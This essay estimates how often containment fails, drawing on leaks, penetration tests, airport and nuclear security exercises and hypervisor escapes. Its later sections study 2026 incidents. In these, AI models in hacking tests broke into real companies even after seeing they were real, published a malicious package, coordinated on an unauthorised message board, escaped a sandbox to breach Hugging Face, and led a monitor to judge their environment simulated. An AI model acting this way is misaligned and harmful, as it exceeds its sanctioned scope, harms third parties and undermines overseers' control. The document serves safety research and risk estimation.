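At that rate, a person who held a clearance for 40 years would have about a 1 in 420,000 chance of causing a leak like Snowden's. Vetting seems unlikely to improve much on this by identifying that person in advance. But the same rate across the whole cleared population means a major leak every four years on average, and a 71 per cent chance of at least one in any five-year period.

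The size of the cleared population hardly affects the rate. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) put it at 5.1 million people in 2013, and using that figure for every year would change the rate only to 1 in 20 million. The small number of leaks creates more uncertainty, since the 95 per cent interval for four leaks runs from one every 15 years to one every 19 months.

The estimate also depends on which leaks are counted, because "major" has no fixed meaning. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent a single secret report to journalists in 2017, and Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, leaked documents about Israeli military plans in 2024. Including both would make six leaks, or one every two years and eight months. Starting the original list in 2011 would remove Manning's leak and give one every five years. None of these counts includes people who passed secrets to a foreign government without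 publishing them, so the estimate is a lower bound on all insider theft.

The rate per person also averages over people with very different opportunities to leak. About 1.3 million of the eligible people in 2019 had no current access to anything classified. If the government had withdrawn their eligibility, the leak rate per eligible person would have risen by 44 per cent, while the number of leaks would presumably have stayed the same. A better denominator would be the number of people who could copy large quantities of secret material without a second person's approval, but the official reports do not give that number.

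## How often hired attackers succeed

Hired attackers report their failures as well as their successes, so their tests give a success rate. The same rate cannot be calculated for real intrusions into, for example, a ministry's network, because intruders do not report failed attempts and nobody knows how many there were.

The US Air Force ran an early test of this kind on Multics, an operating system designed with security in mind that let many people share one computer while keeping their files apart. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) described the work, which ran from March 1972 to June 1973 and uncovered serious flaws. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) maintained that Multics had been more secure than both its contemporaries and the systems of 2002. They thought the individual flaws mattered much less than their demonstration that malicious software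 could subvert the protection itself. An attacker who gets in once can leave a trap door, a hidden entrance that may still work after the owner has fixed the original flaw.

*Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), sent to colleagues that February, lists verified holes that nobody had yet repaired in MIT's copy of the system. Security engineers now call the cycle of attacking a system and repairing the holes found "penetrate and patch", usually as a criticism. It does nothing about the holes that testers never reached. One Multics flaw, in how the system checked the values that programs passed to one another, led to a broader fix. Saltzer and his colleague Mike Schroeder proposed that the hardware do the check every time, and Honeywell built this into later Multics machines, dealing with a whole type of mistake at once.

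### Agreeing, scoping and scoring a test

The owner and the testers agree beforehand on the targets, the timing, which methods are off limits, where the attackers start and what counts as success. In a penetration test, the attackers usually try to find as many weaknesses as they can in the agreed systems. In a red-team exercise, they imitate a likely enemy and pursue a goal, such as reaching a particular file. The owner often keeps a red-team exercise secret from the defending staff to find out whether they notice the attack.

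These choices can decide the result. According to the reporter Lygaas, GAO reviewed one test in which a weapon system satisfactorily kept out remote users but not insiders. The same system would therefore have passed a test limited to remote attacks and failed one in which testers started with an insider's access.

Whatever the terms, the result is a conditional rate, so it leaves out how often anyone would have attacked uninvited.

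### Weapon systems and critical infrastructure

The best-known official result is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers routinely found weaknesses that could defeat a system's mission in nearly all the weapon systems under development. In one case, a team of two got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day (OODA Loop, *GAO Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems*, 2018). In another, the attackers needed only a technique that requires little expertise. Many owners did not realise that testers had hacked their systems. Pentagon programme officials had been highly confident that the systems were secure (Clark, *Document*, 2018).

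"Nearly all" is the share of systems with at least one serious weakness, so it counts barrier lapses and isn't a success rate for attacks. It doesn't show how many attacks the testers tried or how many failed.

The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), publishes figures with a clearer denominator. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 6 of 12 systems as survivable in the financial year 2025, meaning that they could keep working under attack. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E judged 40 of 132 survivable, or 30 per cent. It rated four of the other six systems from 2025 not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

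The rise from 30 to 50 per cent may be real, but if the true share were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would pass by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The verdict also covers other threats, such as missiles and jamming, so not all the systems that fell short did so because of hacking.

DOT&E also sends red teams against the networks that American forces use every day. It supported more than 70 assessments in 2025, including nine in which a team tried to get into secure buildings in person. The teams on those nine missions found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder reach the networks. DOT&E gives no overall success rate in its public report, but says that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access. The defences may have improved, or the teams may have fallen behind, since DOT&E also says they need more resources. In an earlier report, DOT&E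 also noted that red teams were having more difficulty, but estimated that the defences were not improving faster than the adversaries.

The most useful official tests of civilian organisations come from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Its *Correction* (2024), a bulletin on the results, reports 143 risk and vulnerability assessments across several sectors of critical infrastructure in the financial year 2023. The news site The Record puts the previous year's total at 121, but describes the targets as federal agencies. For the second year in a row, assessors most often got in through valid accounts, such as an administrator's account with its default password or one that had belonged to a former employee.

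CISA's *Cyber Assessments* explains that the agency's published success rates are for each tactic and technique. The share of organisations that the testers got into could be much higher. If testers try five unrelated techniques on each organisation, and each technique works 20 per cent of the time, at least one will work against 67 per cent of organisations.

### Airports and nuclear plants

Tests of physical security have produced both the worst and some of the best official results. In 2015, ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that US airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover testers tried to carry mock weapons through checkpoints. One tester set off the alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

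The figure of 67 comes from officials who had heard the results, because the government classified the report. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, supported the general picture when he told a Senate committee that the results were "disappointing and troubling" (Roth, 2015, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). His testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. They got consistent results at eight airports of different sizes, which suggests a common cause rather than a few bad airports. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reports that a source put the failure rate in another round of tests at about 80 per cent.

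Airports also show that the failure rate per attack can be very different from the failure rate per year. Screeners checked about 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015, and hardly any were trying to smuggle a bomb, so a checkpoint can go years without letting an attacker through even if it would miss most of those who tried.

American nuclear plants do far better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock assaults, called force-on-force exercises, at each plant every three years. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the procedure. Inspectors first tour the site, study where the guards stand and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios that target the weak points they find, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough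 safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. One group of guards fights them with simulated weapons while the normal guard force keeps protecting the plant.

The NRC grades an exercise as effective if the guards successfully carry out their approved strategy, and ineffective if they do not. The grade is marginal if they save the plant but lose some of the equipment first, and indeterminate if something goes wrong with the exercise itself. Of the 33 exercises in 2025, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC reported one ineffective exercise out of 35 for 2023, and the trade magazine POWER reported one failure out of 23 for 2014.

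| Tests | Number | Failures by the defenders | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints, 2015 | 70 | 67 | 96% | 88–99% |
| Nuclear sites, 2014 | 23 | 1 | 4% | 0.1–22% |
| Nuclear sites, 2023 | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Nuclear sites, 2025 | 33 | 2 | 6% | 0.7–20% |

The gap is too wide to be chance. The attackers' skill can't explain it either, since untrained auditors got past airport security, while nuclear plants mostly held off assaults that military specialists had helped to plan. The plants probably did better partly because their guards know when they are in an exercise. The guards also know what kind of attacker to expect, because the NRC defines the threat that plants must be able to defeat. An airport screener has to notice one dangerous object among thousands of harmless bags, with no reason to expect it that day. So the nuclear figure measures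 how well guards carry out a plan when they are ready for an attack, rather than the everyday vigilance measured at airports. A nuclear plant might do much worse in a surprise test.

### What the better defenders do

Warning probably isn't the whole explanation, because the plants also respond to their failures differently. When an exercise reveals a significant weakness, the plant takes temporary measures while it works on a permanent repair, and it faces new scenarios three years later. Between zero and two exercises were ineffective each year from 2018 to 2025.

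*Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that the inspector general's office had carried out eight covert audits of airport screening since 2004. When the office tested checked-baggage screening in 2014, it found no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of spending in between. The screening agency had no process for working out why its equipment failed tests, so it had little basis for deciding what to fix.

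Military evidence also suggests that practice helps. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2020) reports that commands which routinely train under simulated cyberattack are better at keeping their critical missions going. This is a correlation, and commands that train this way may also have better staff. In 2025 DOT&E saw Navy ships report more incidents when its red teams attacked them, which meant the ships were missing fewer of the staged attacks. It credited the improvement to a defence team that works with the ships and circulates planned responses before each assessment.

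Some organisations have their attackers and defenders work side by side, a practice called purple teaming. The attackers show the defenders a weakness, the system's owner fixes it almost immediately, and the attackers check whether the fix works. This is a poor measure of how often attackers succeed, because the defenders get help throughout, but it probably improves security faster than a report that arrives months later.

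Designers can go further and assume that an intruder is already inside the network, so that it checks every request instead of trusting anyone who has gained access. DOT&E reported in 2022 that years of assessments had confirmed this assumption for the Pentagon's own networks. It thought that even partly adopting this design could help, if well-trained defenders supported it.

### Virtual machines and containers

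Guards and military networks are very different from the software that a sandbox runs on. Many sandboxes use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a program called a hypervisor isolates from everything else on the same hardware. Others use a container, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the core of one operating system. Nobody publishes a failure rate for either, but public hacking contests show that skilled people can break out of both.

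The main contest is Pwn2Own, which pays researchers to demonstrate attacks on current products using previously unknown flaws. In Berlin in 2025, a researcher from the security company STAR Labs broke VMware ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies use. STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) calls this a first in the contest's history. Two of his colleagues broke Docker Desktop, a popular program for running containers.

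Researchers repeated both kinds of success a year later. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, the organiser's own account (Childs, 2026), lists one successful attack and one failure against NVIDIA's container software on the first day, and one of each against the ESXi hypervisor on the last day. The successful ESXi attack also crossed the boundary between customers on the same machine and earned $200,000. The first successful attack on Windows 11 at the same contest, which gave the attackers fuller control of a machine they could already use, earned $30,000. The difference suggests that escaping from a hypervisor is still hard, although the organisers may also pay more because such a flaw affects more people.

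One success and one failure do not imply a failure rate of 50 per cent, because researchers who found no flaw never enter. Entrants arrive with an attack they have already built, and those who fail on stage have mostly run out of time. The rate also depends on whether withdrawn entries count. Of the 22 entries on the opening day of the 2026 contest, against all kinds of products, 16 worked on stage, three failed and the entrants withdrew three. The success rate was 84 per cent of the attacks that went ahead, or 73 per cent of those entered. Three of the 16 successes relied on flaws that somebody had already reported.

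In two consecutive years, the contests exposed serious flaws in up-to-date isolation software. Such a flaw could also lead to common-cause failure, because every sandbox running the same version has the flaw until its owner installs a patch.

### Which way the figures lean

Some biases make defences look worse than they are. Owners often order a test because they suspect a problem, or because they have just built something and want to find its faults before anyone relies on it. The weapon systems GAO reviewed were still under development, so they had not yet had the repairs that the tests were meant to prompt. This bias is weaker in DOT&E's figures because DOT&E chooses systems mainly for their cost and importance.

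Publicity has a similar effect. The public knows about the 67 failures at airports because officials told a journalist, which they might not have done if screeners had failed only five tests. The nuclear results are less affected by this, because the law requires the NRC to report them to Congress every year. Companies that sell penetration tests publish success rates, but they choose which customers to include and benefit when the results are alarming.

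Other biases make defences look better. DOT&E considered the testing adequate in only 16 of the 26 evaluations it graded in 2025, partly because some networks were off limits to the testers. Commanders remain wary of simulated attacks that might spoil the rest of an exercise. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) also warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and foreign states' hackers. The nuclear record may soon become harder to interpret too. The NRC plans to stop running the exercises itself after 2028 and instead watch each plant conduct a single exercise, which the plant will help design.

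Time is probably the largest of these limits. Suppose a skilled attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting into a system on any given day. The attacker would get in during a ten-day test only about 10 per cent of the time, and most owners would conclude that their defences were good. Over a year, the attacker would get in 97 per cent of the time. The daily chance probably varies in practice, but spies have stayed on isolated networks for years, far longer than any ordinary test. Most published success rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a skilled and patient attacker, though they may well be too high for a casual one.

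Many tests also stop once the attackers reach their goal. This leaves the owner with little idea of how many other routes were open, though it does not distort the test's success rate. GAO thought the weaknesses the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total. Suppose a system has five separate weaknesses, and a team has a 30 per cent chance of finding each one in the time allowed. The team will get in 83 per cent of the time. If the owner then repairs the weakness the team used, the next team will still get in 76 per cent of the time.

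## The record of AI sandboxes

A model's run leaves a transcript of everything the model did and much of the reasoning it gave, which is a fuller record than the testers' report from a penetration test. Developers can search these transcripts for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Searches like this uncovered most of the sandbox failures now known from 2026.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic started its first search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It collected 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and had an AI agent go through the transcripts. It suspended its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs.

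Four of the six runs were part of one incident. Opus 4.7 was struggling to get the flag from a fictional company, found a real company with nearly the same name online, and broke into that one. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real but carried on. In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

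All six runs used tests built by Irregular, a company that several developers hire to probe their models before release. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open. Anthropic thinks checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs as the tests ran, would have helped expose the fault sooner. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed an intruder.

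In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the run, but a fault in the test software stopped it. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

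Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity, though it may have found milder ones.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A method that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6 per cent of the time. An AI reviewer can also miss an incident because of the reasoning it reads. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A reviewer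 that read the same reasoning in a transcript could make the same mistake, so four incidents is best treated as a minimum.

### The same opening at other developers

Other developers had used Irregular's tests too. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that Irregular had told it of an incident six days earlier. During a test that was supposed to be offline, an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked a third-party service during a test with misconfigured internet access, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests*.

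Google was the last of the four developers to confirm an incident. In *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, published on 18 September, Sabin (2026) reported that Gemini had used basic techniques to break into three companies' systems in May, and had stopped each time once it identified the company as real. Irregular confirmed that the other developers' incidents had the same cause.

These disclosures add up to nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes them all as one underlying issue that originated in a single test scenario. Anthropic, however, says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and that the fourth involved another challenge in the same environment. The two accounts may be compatible if Irregular is referring mainly to the scenario with the unlucky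 company name, which affected models from several developers.

That scenario also means some victims may appear in more than one developer's total. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. There could therefore be fewer than nine victims and as few as one fault.

It is also not entirely clear that everyone meant to block internet access. Irregular said Gemini was not supposed to be able to get online. But a source told Axios that these tests typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how they should run. If a developer had knowingly accepted internet access, its incident would be a scope violation, not a containment failure. Anthropic and OpenAI both say the models' instructions ruled out internet access, which is good evidence that they meant to block it. The evidence of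 what Google and Meta intended is weaker.

METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. It did not say how many runs it had scanned, so the result can't set an upper bound on the rate of such hacking. The same post shows how easily odd activity can go unnoticed in this work. Earlier in the year, a thief used METR's account with an AI developer for about three weeks and consumed credits worth roughly $600,000. The theft went unnoticed partly because METR was accustomed to very heavy usage and strange error messages.

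Two other lists are less useful for measuring a rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but the cases come from many settings and there is no total number of runs to divide them by. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) adds Moonshot, a Chinese developer, to the developers whose models got out of test environments. Its summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for counting Moonshot as a fifth developer.

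Anthropic has also given METR wide access to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but no findings seem to be public yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it does not contain findings from this investigation.

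### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's other incident differed because its models got through an existing barrier. They had no direct internet access but reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

By 26 May, agents had obtained internet access that OpenAI did not allow, and an internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until late on 4 July, when their activity crashed an internal service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control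 of that service. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it with fixes, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight on 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether any of its data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July it found evidence that the intruders were probably its own agents.

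The internet was outside the boundary that OpenAI had set for these agents, so the first known escape was in May, and the escape that led to Hugging Face began on 8 July. The weeks between the two are the most worrying part of the record. OpenAI had an alert in June and proof of a serious breach by 5 July, but each time the tests continued or soon resumed. Although OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, agents escaped again within about a day of the restart.

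This incident is also difficult to count. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If there were 30,000 agents, 2.3 per cent of them took part. But agents that found the board could use what others had already discovered, so their escapes were not independent, and the incident is closer to one failure of the barrier than to 700.

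The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, so their counts don't cover the earlier internet access. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated and responded.

OpenAI's data suggest that the most dangerous runs are those in which a model cannot finish its task inside the sandbox, since it then has more reason to look outside. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and some of those may be impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Anthropic's incidents fit the same pattern, as Opus 4.6 and the research model could not reach their intended targets and Opus 4.7 could not find its flag.

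### How long the breaches went unnoticed

The developers' detection lags ranged from days to months.

| Breach | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | 7 months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the other three | April | 24 July | 3 months |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI, escape that reached Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |

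The UK AI Security Institute's lag, by comparison, was about three days.

The three longer lags ended for much the same reason. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Irregular told the other developers at about the time Anthropic raised the problem with it. If OpenAI's models had not attacked a company that noticed, the open connection might have gone undiscovered for much longer. These lags therefore reflect one lucky discovery more than how quickly developers usually find a breach.

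OpenAI's lag depends on what counts as discovery. The alert that stopped the tests came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, but an internal team had seen some of that access almost immediately. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents, who had the authority to stop the tests, had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

According to Irregular, monitoring is hard because nearly everything the model does in a hacking test is an attack, so ordinary security tools flag permitted actions as well as prohibited ones. The incidents also tended to occur late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

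### Three rates from one record

The record yields at least three failure rates, which differ enormously.

| Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|
| 6 harmful runs in 141,006 | About 4 in 100,000 runs |
| 7 harmful runs in 481 million | About 1.5 in 100 million transcripts |
| 4 developers with an incident in 4 developer-years | About 1 per developer-year |

The rate of 4 in 100,000 measures how often Claude attacked an outsider in hacking tests where Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. At that rate, another 5,000 runs under the same conditions would produce about 0.2 harmful ones on average. Treating the six runs as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000. But Claude attacked the same company in the same scenario in four of them. Counting three incidents instead gives about 2 in 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2. These figures exclude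 the seventh run because it came from transcripts outside the 141,006.

Irregular itself reports a similar figure for several developers' models, with incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

The rate per transcript is nearly 3,000 times lower than the rate per hacking run, even though it includes one more harmful run, mostly because its denominator is so much larger. Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, and a large share of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which the model had no instruction to attack anything and may have had no way out. Including them made sense for finding incidents, but it makes the rate look reassuring for a reason unrelated to containment. If Anthropic had searched twice as many harmless transcripts, the rate would have halved. The figure of 1.5 in 100 million measures only how often a transcript picked at random from that collection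 contains a serious incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each had at least one containment failure in 2026, so a large developer that tested its models' hacking ability as they did should probably have expected one that year. The four developers had ten incidents in total, including the attack on Hugging Face, or 2.5 per developer-year.

That figure also has problems. The four developers are in the sample because they disclosed an incident. If six others ran similar tests and had none, the share would be 4 in 10. All four shared a supplier, so their failures are not independent evidence about how often developers make mistakes. A developer-year can contain a few hundred runs or several hundred thousand, so the rate is a poor guide for anyone working on a different scale.

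None of the three is the rate at which sealed sandboxes fail. In Anthropic's incidents the connection was open, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by Claude to escape, so these runs provide little if any evidence about the strength of a sealed sandbox. The internet may also have been unreachable in many of the 141,006 runs, and those runs belong in a different calculation.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts does not give a reliable upper bound on how often Claude breaks through a working barrier. Applying the rule of three to zero breakthroughs would give a bound of about 0.6 in 100 million, but the total includes a great many transcripts in which nothing tested a barrier. The search was also for incidents that harmed outsiders, so it could have missed a model that got out of its own machine and went no further.

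OpenAI's incident is the only one of the ten in which models are known to have defeated a barrier that was working more or less as its designers intended. This happened more than once at OpenAI within two months. A failure rate can't be calculated from this, because nobody has published how many times models tried to get out of a comparable sandbox and failed.

### Open barriers and harmful models

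In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model suitable aims and scruples. The models had been told they were offline, and their reasoning described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

It changed its mind in September. It now thinks the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also concedes that what Claude said did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

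The evidence comes mainly from replaying parts of the runs. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results it had received during the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79 per cent of these to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. When researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but was about as likely to go ahead. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when it read an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

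The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5 or 6 per cent of the time.

Irregular takes a milder view. It concludes that the incident reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real company in its scenario had such weak security that most leading models could easily break in. Weak security explains how the models were able to get in, but not why they went ahead, particularly in the runs where they had recognised that the company was real.

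Anthropic's two explanations are compatible, because an incident of this kind needs both an opening and a model that misuses it:

harmful runs per run = chance that the barrier is open × chance that the model does harm if it is

Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. An open connection would also have harmed nobody if the models had stayed within the exercise. The six harmful runs can therefore be used to estimate only how likely the two failures are to occur together, and very different probabilities for each failure would fit that estimate.

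| If the model does harm in this share of open runs | Number of open runs among the 141,006 | Chance that the barrier was open |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 8 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 30% | 20 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 1% | 600 | 1 in 235 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 1 in 24 |

If the numbers in the top row are right, openings are very rare and the models are extremely dangerous. If those in the bottom row are right, the models nearly always behave well, but someone left internet access open in thousands of runs.

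Anthropic has tried to measure the second probability directly by recreating the incidents on a simulated internet. Each model received a hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Researchers recorded whether it took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious code or deceiving a person. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82 per cent of the time. The rate was 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both later models, but 22 per cent for the older Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company four times.

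These percentages are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test with an open connection. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Every task was impossible within the rules, whereas most real tasks presumably are not. Whenever a model did serious harm, its reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5's live runs at the UK AI Security Institute avoid this last problem, and by Anthropic's count the model took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of them.

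Irregular's account suggests a much lower figure. The company says that internet access was enabled in the scenario with the unlucky name, but that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. If so, the real situation is probably nearer the bottom of the table, with many open runs and few harmful ones. The replication and Irregular's experience can both be right because they describe different situations. A model with a solvable task may never try the connection, while one that is stuck for hours may use it most of the time. The chance of harm therefore depends heavily on how many tasks in a test are impossible.

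The rate also depends on the instructions and software used with the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with those of its released products. A figure such as 82 per cent therefore applies only to the model and set-up in which it was measured.

For sealed sandboxes, the more relevant measurement is how often a model tries to get out. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking a simulated boundary. Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. However, when the models already had internet access, Mythos 5.1 did harm about as often as Opus 5. A developer who tested only for escape attempts could therefore have wrongly concluded that Mythos 5.1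 was safe to run with internet access.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with flaws made easy to exploit so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of its released models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. OpenAI had seen similar habits grow while training the research model that led the real attack, a model it never intended to release. Rates measured on released models may therefore understate the rates for experimental models that developers run in their own sandboxes.

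If the replication is roughly right about the differences between the models, replacing Mythos 5 with either of the two later models would cut the rate of harmful runs by a factor of about 2.5. The chance that the barrier is open is far less certain. The highest plausible value in the table is 800 times the lowest, and no developer has published the number of runs in which the model could reach the internet.

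## Turning rates from other fields into a prior

There is little direct evidence on how often AI sandboxes fail, so a developer needs a starting estimate from elsewhere. The case for taking it from laboratories, classified networks and hired attackers rests on three premises.

1. Experienced institutions with strong reasons to contain something still fail at a measurable rate.
2. AI sandboxes share the causes of those failures.
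3. AI developers are not known to contain better than those institutions.
4. So an estimate of how often AI sandboxes fail should start at or above the rate in those institutions.

Failure rates from virus laboratories can inform a prior for AI sandboxes as long as both fail for similar reasons, such as a wrong setting that nobody checked, even if they differ in other ways. Testing this requires comparing the causes one by one, so I assume for now that they are similar.

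### Objections and replies

The failure rates may come from a biased set of institutions, because people start counting failures after a scandal and nobody publishes studies of institutions that haven't failed. This is a good objection to using famous escapes, such as the live anthrax that Dugway posted, but it is weaker against records that regulators collect routinely. American laboratories have to report infections with select agents, and the nuclear regulator publishes exercise results whether plants pass or fail. Chance can't explain away the laboratory record either, since the lower limit for four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is about 0.05 per cent a year. Unreported infections would make the true rate higher.

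Some people would object that figures like these are not objective probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, treats this as a difference of degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

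A more serious objection to the claim that developers are not known to be better at containment is that they have advantages a laboratory lacks. They can rebuild a sandbox in minutes, record every command and stop all their runs at once. They have also made changes since the incidents. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without safeguards against hacking. It also found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents.

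These advantages help only if developers use them. Anthropic had a full record of its January incident but did not find it until August. It also tested the new monitors under easier conditions than they will face in practice, because it already knew what they had to catch. Before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain. The improvements are a good reason to expect fewer failures, but there is no long record yet to show how many fewer.

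Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a lack of evidence that developers are better doesn't show that they aren't. Someone with no evidence either way should put the estimate around the borrowed rate and allow for the true rate being higher or lower.

Part of the conclusion still holds after averaging over that uncertainty. Suppose the borrowed rate is 0.2 per cent a year, and a developer thinks its own rate is equally likely to be a tenth of that, the same, or ten times as high. The average of 0.02, 0.2 and 2 per cent is 0.74 per cent, nearly four times the borrowed rate, because the high possibility raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. Another reason to expect a higher rate is that a model may try to escape, which a virus cannot do. Still, a developer with a long record of no failures under realistic conditions could reasonably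 start lower, so the borrowed rate is a default to use in the absence of such evidence.

### One sandbox, many classes

A sandbox also fits many descriptions, and each leads to a different record of containment failures, so there is no single "rate in those institutions" for the argument to use.

| True description of the sandbox | Comparable record | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A facility that contains something dangerous | BSL-3 laboratories, 2004–2010 | 0.2% per laboratory-year |
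| A site whose guards expect a skilled attack | Nuclear plants, 2025 | 6% of exercises |
| A checkpoint that has to spot something rare | Airport screening, 2015 | 96% of tests |
| A place where Claude attempts hacking tasks | Anthropic's first search | 4 in 100,000 runs |
| Part of a large AI developer's test programme | Four developers, 2026 | About 1 per developer-year |

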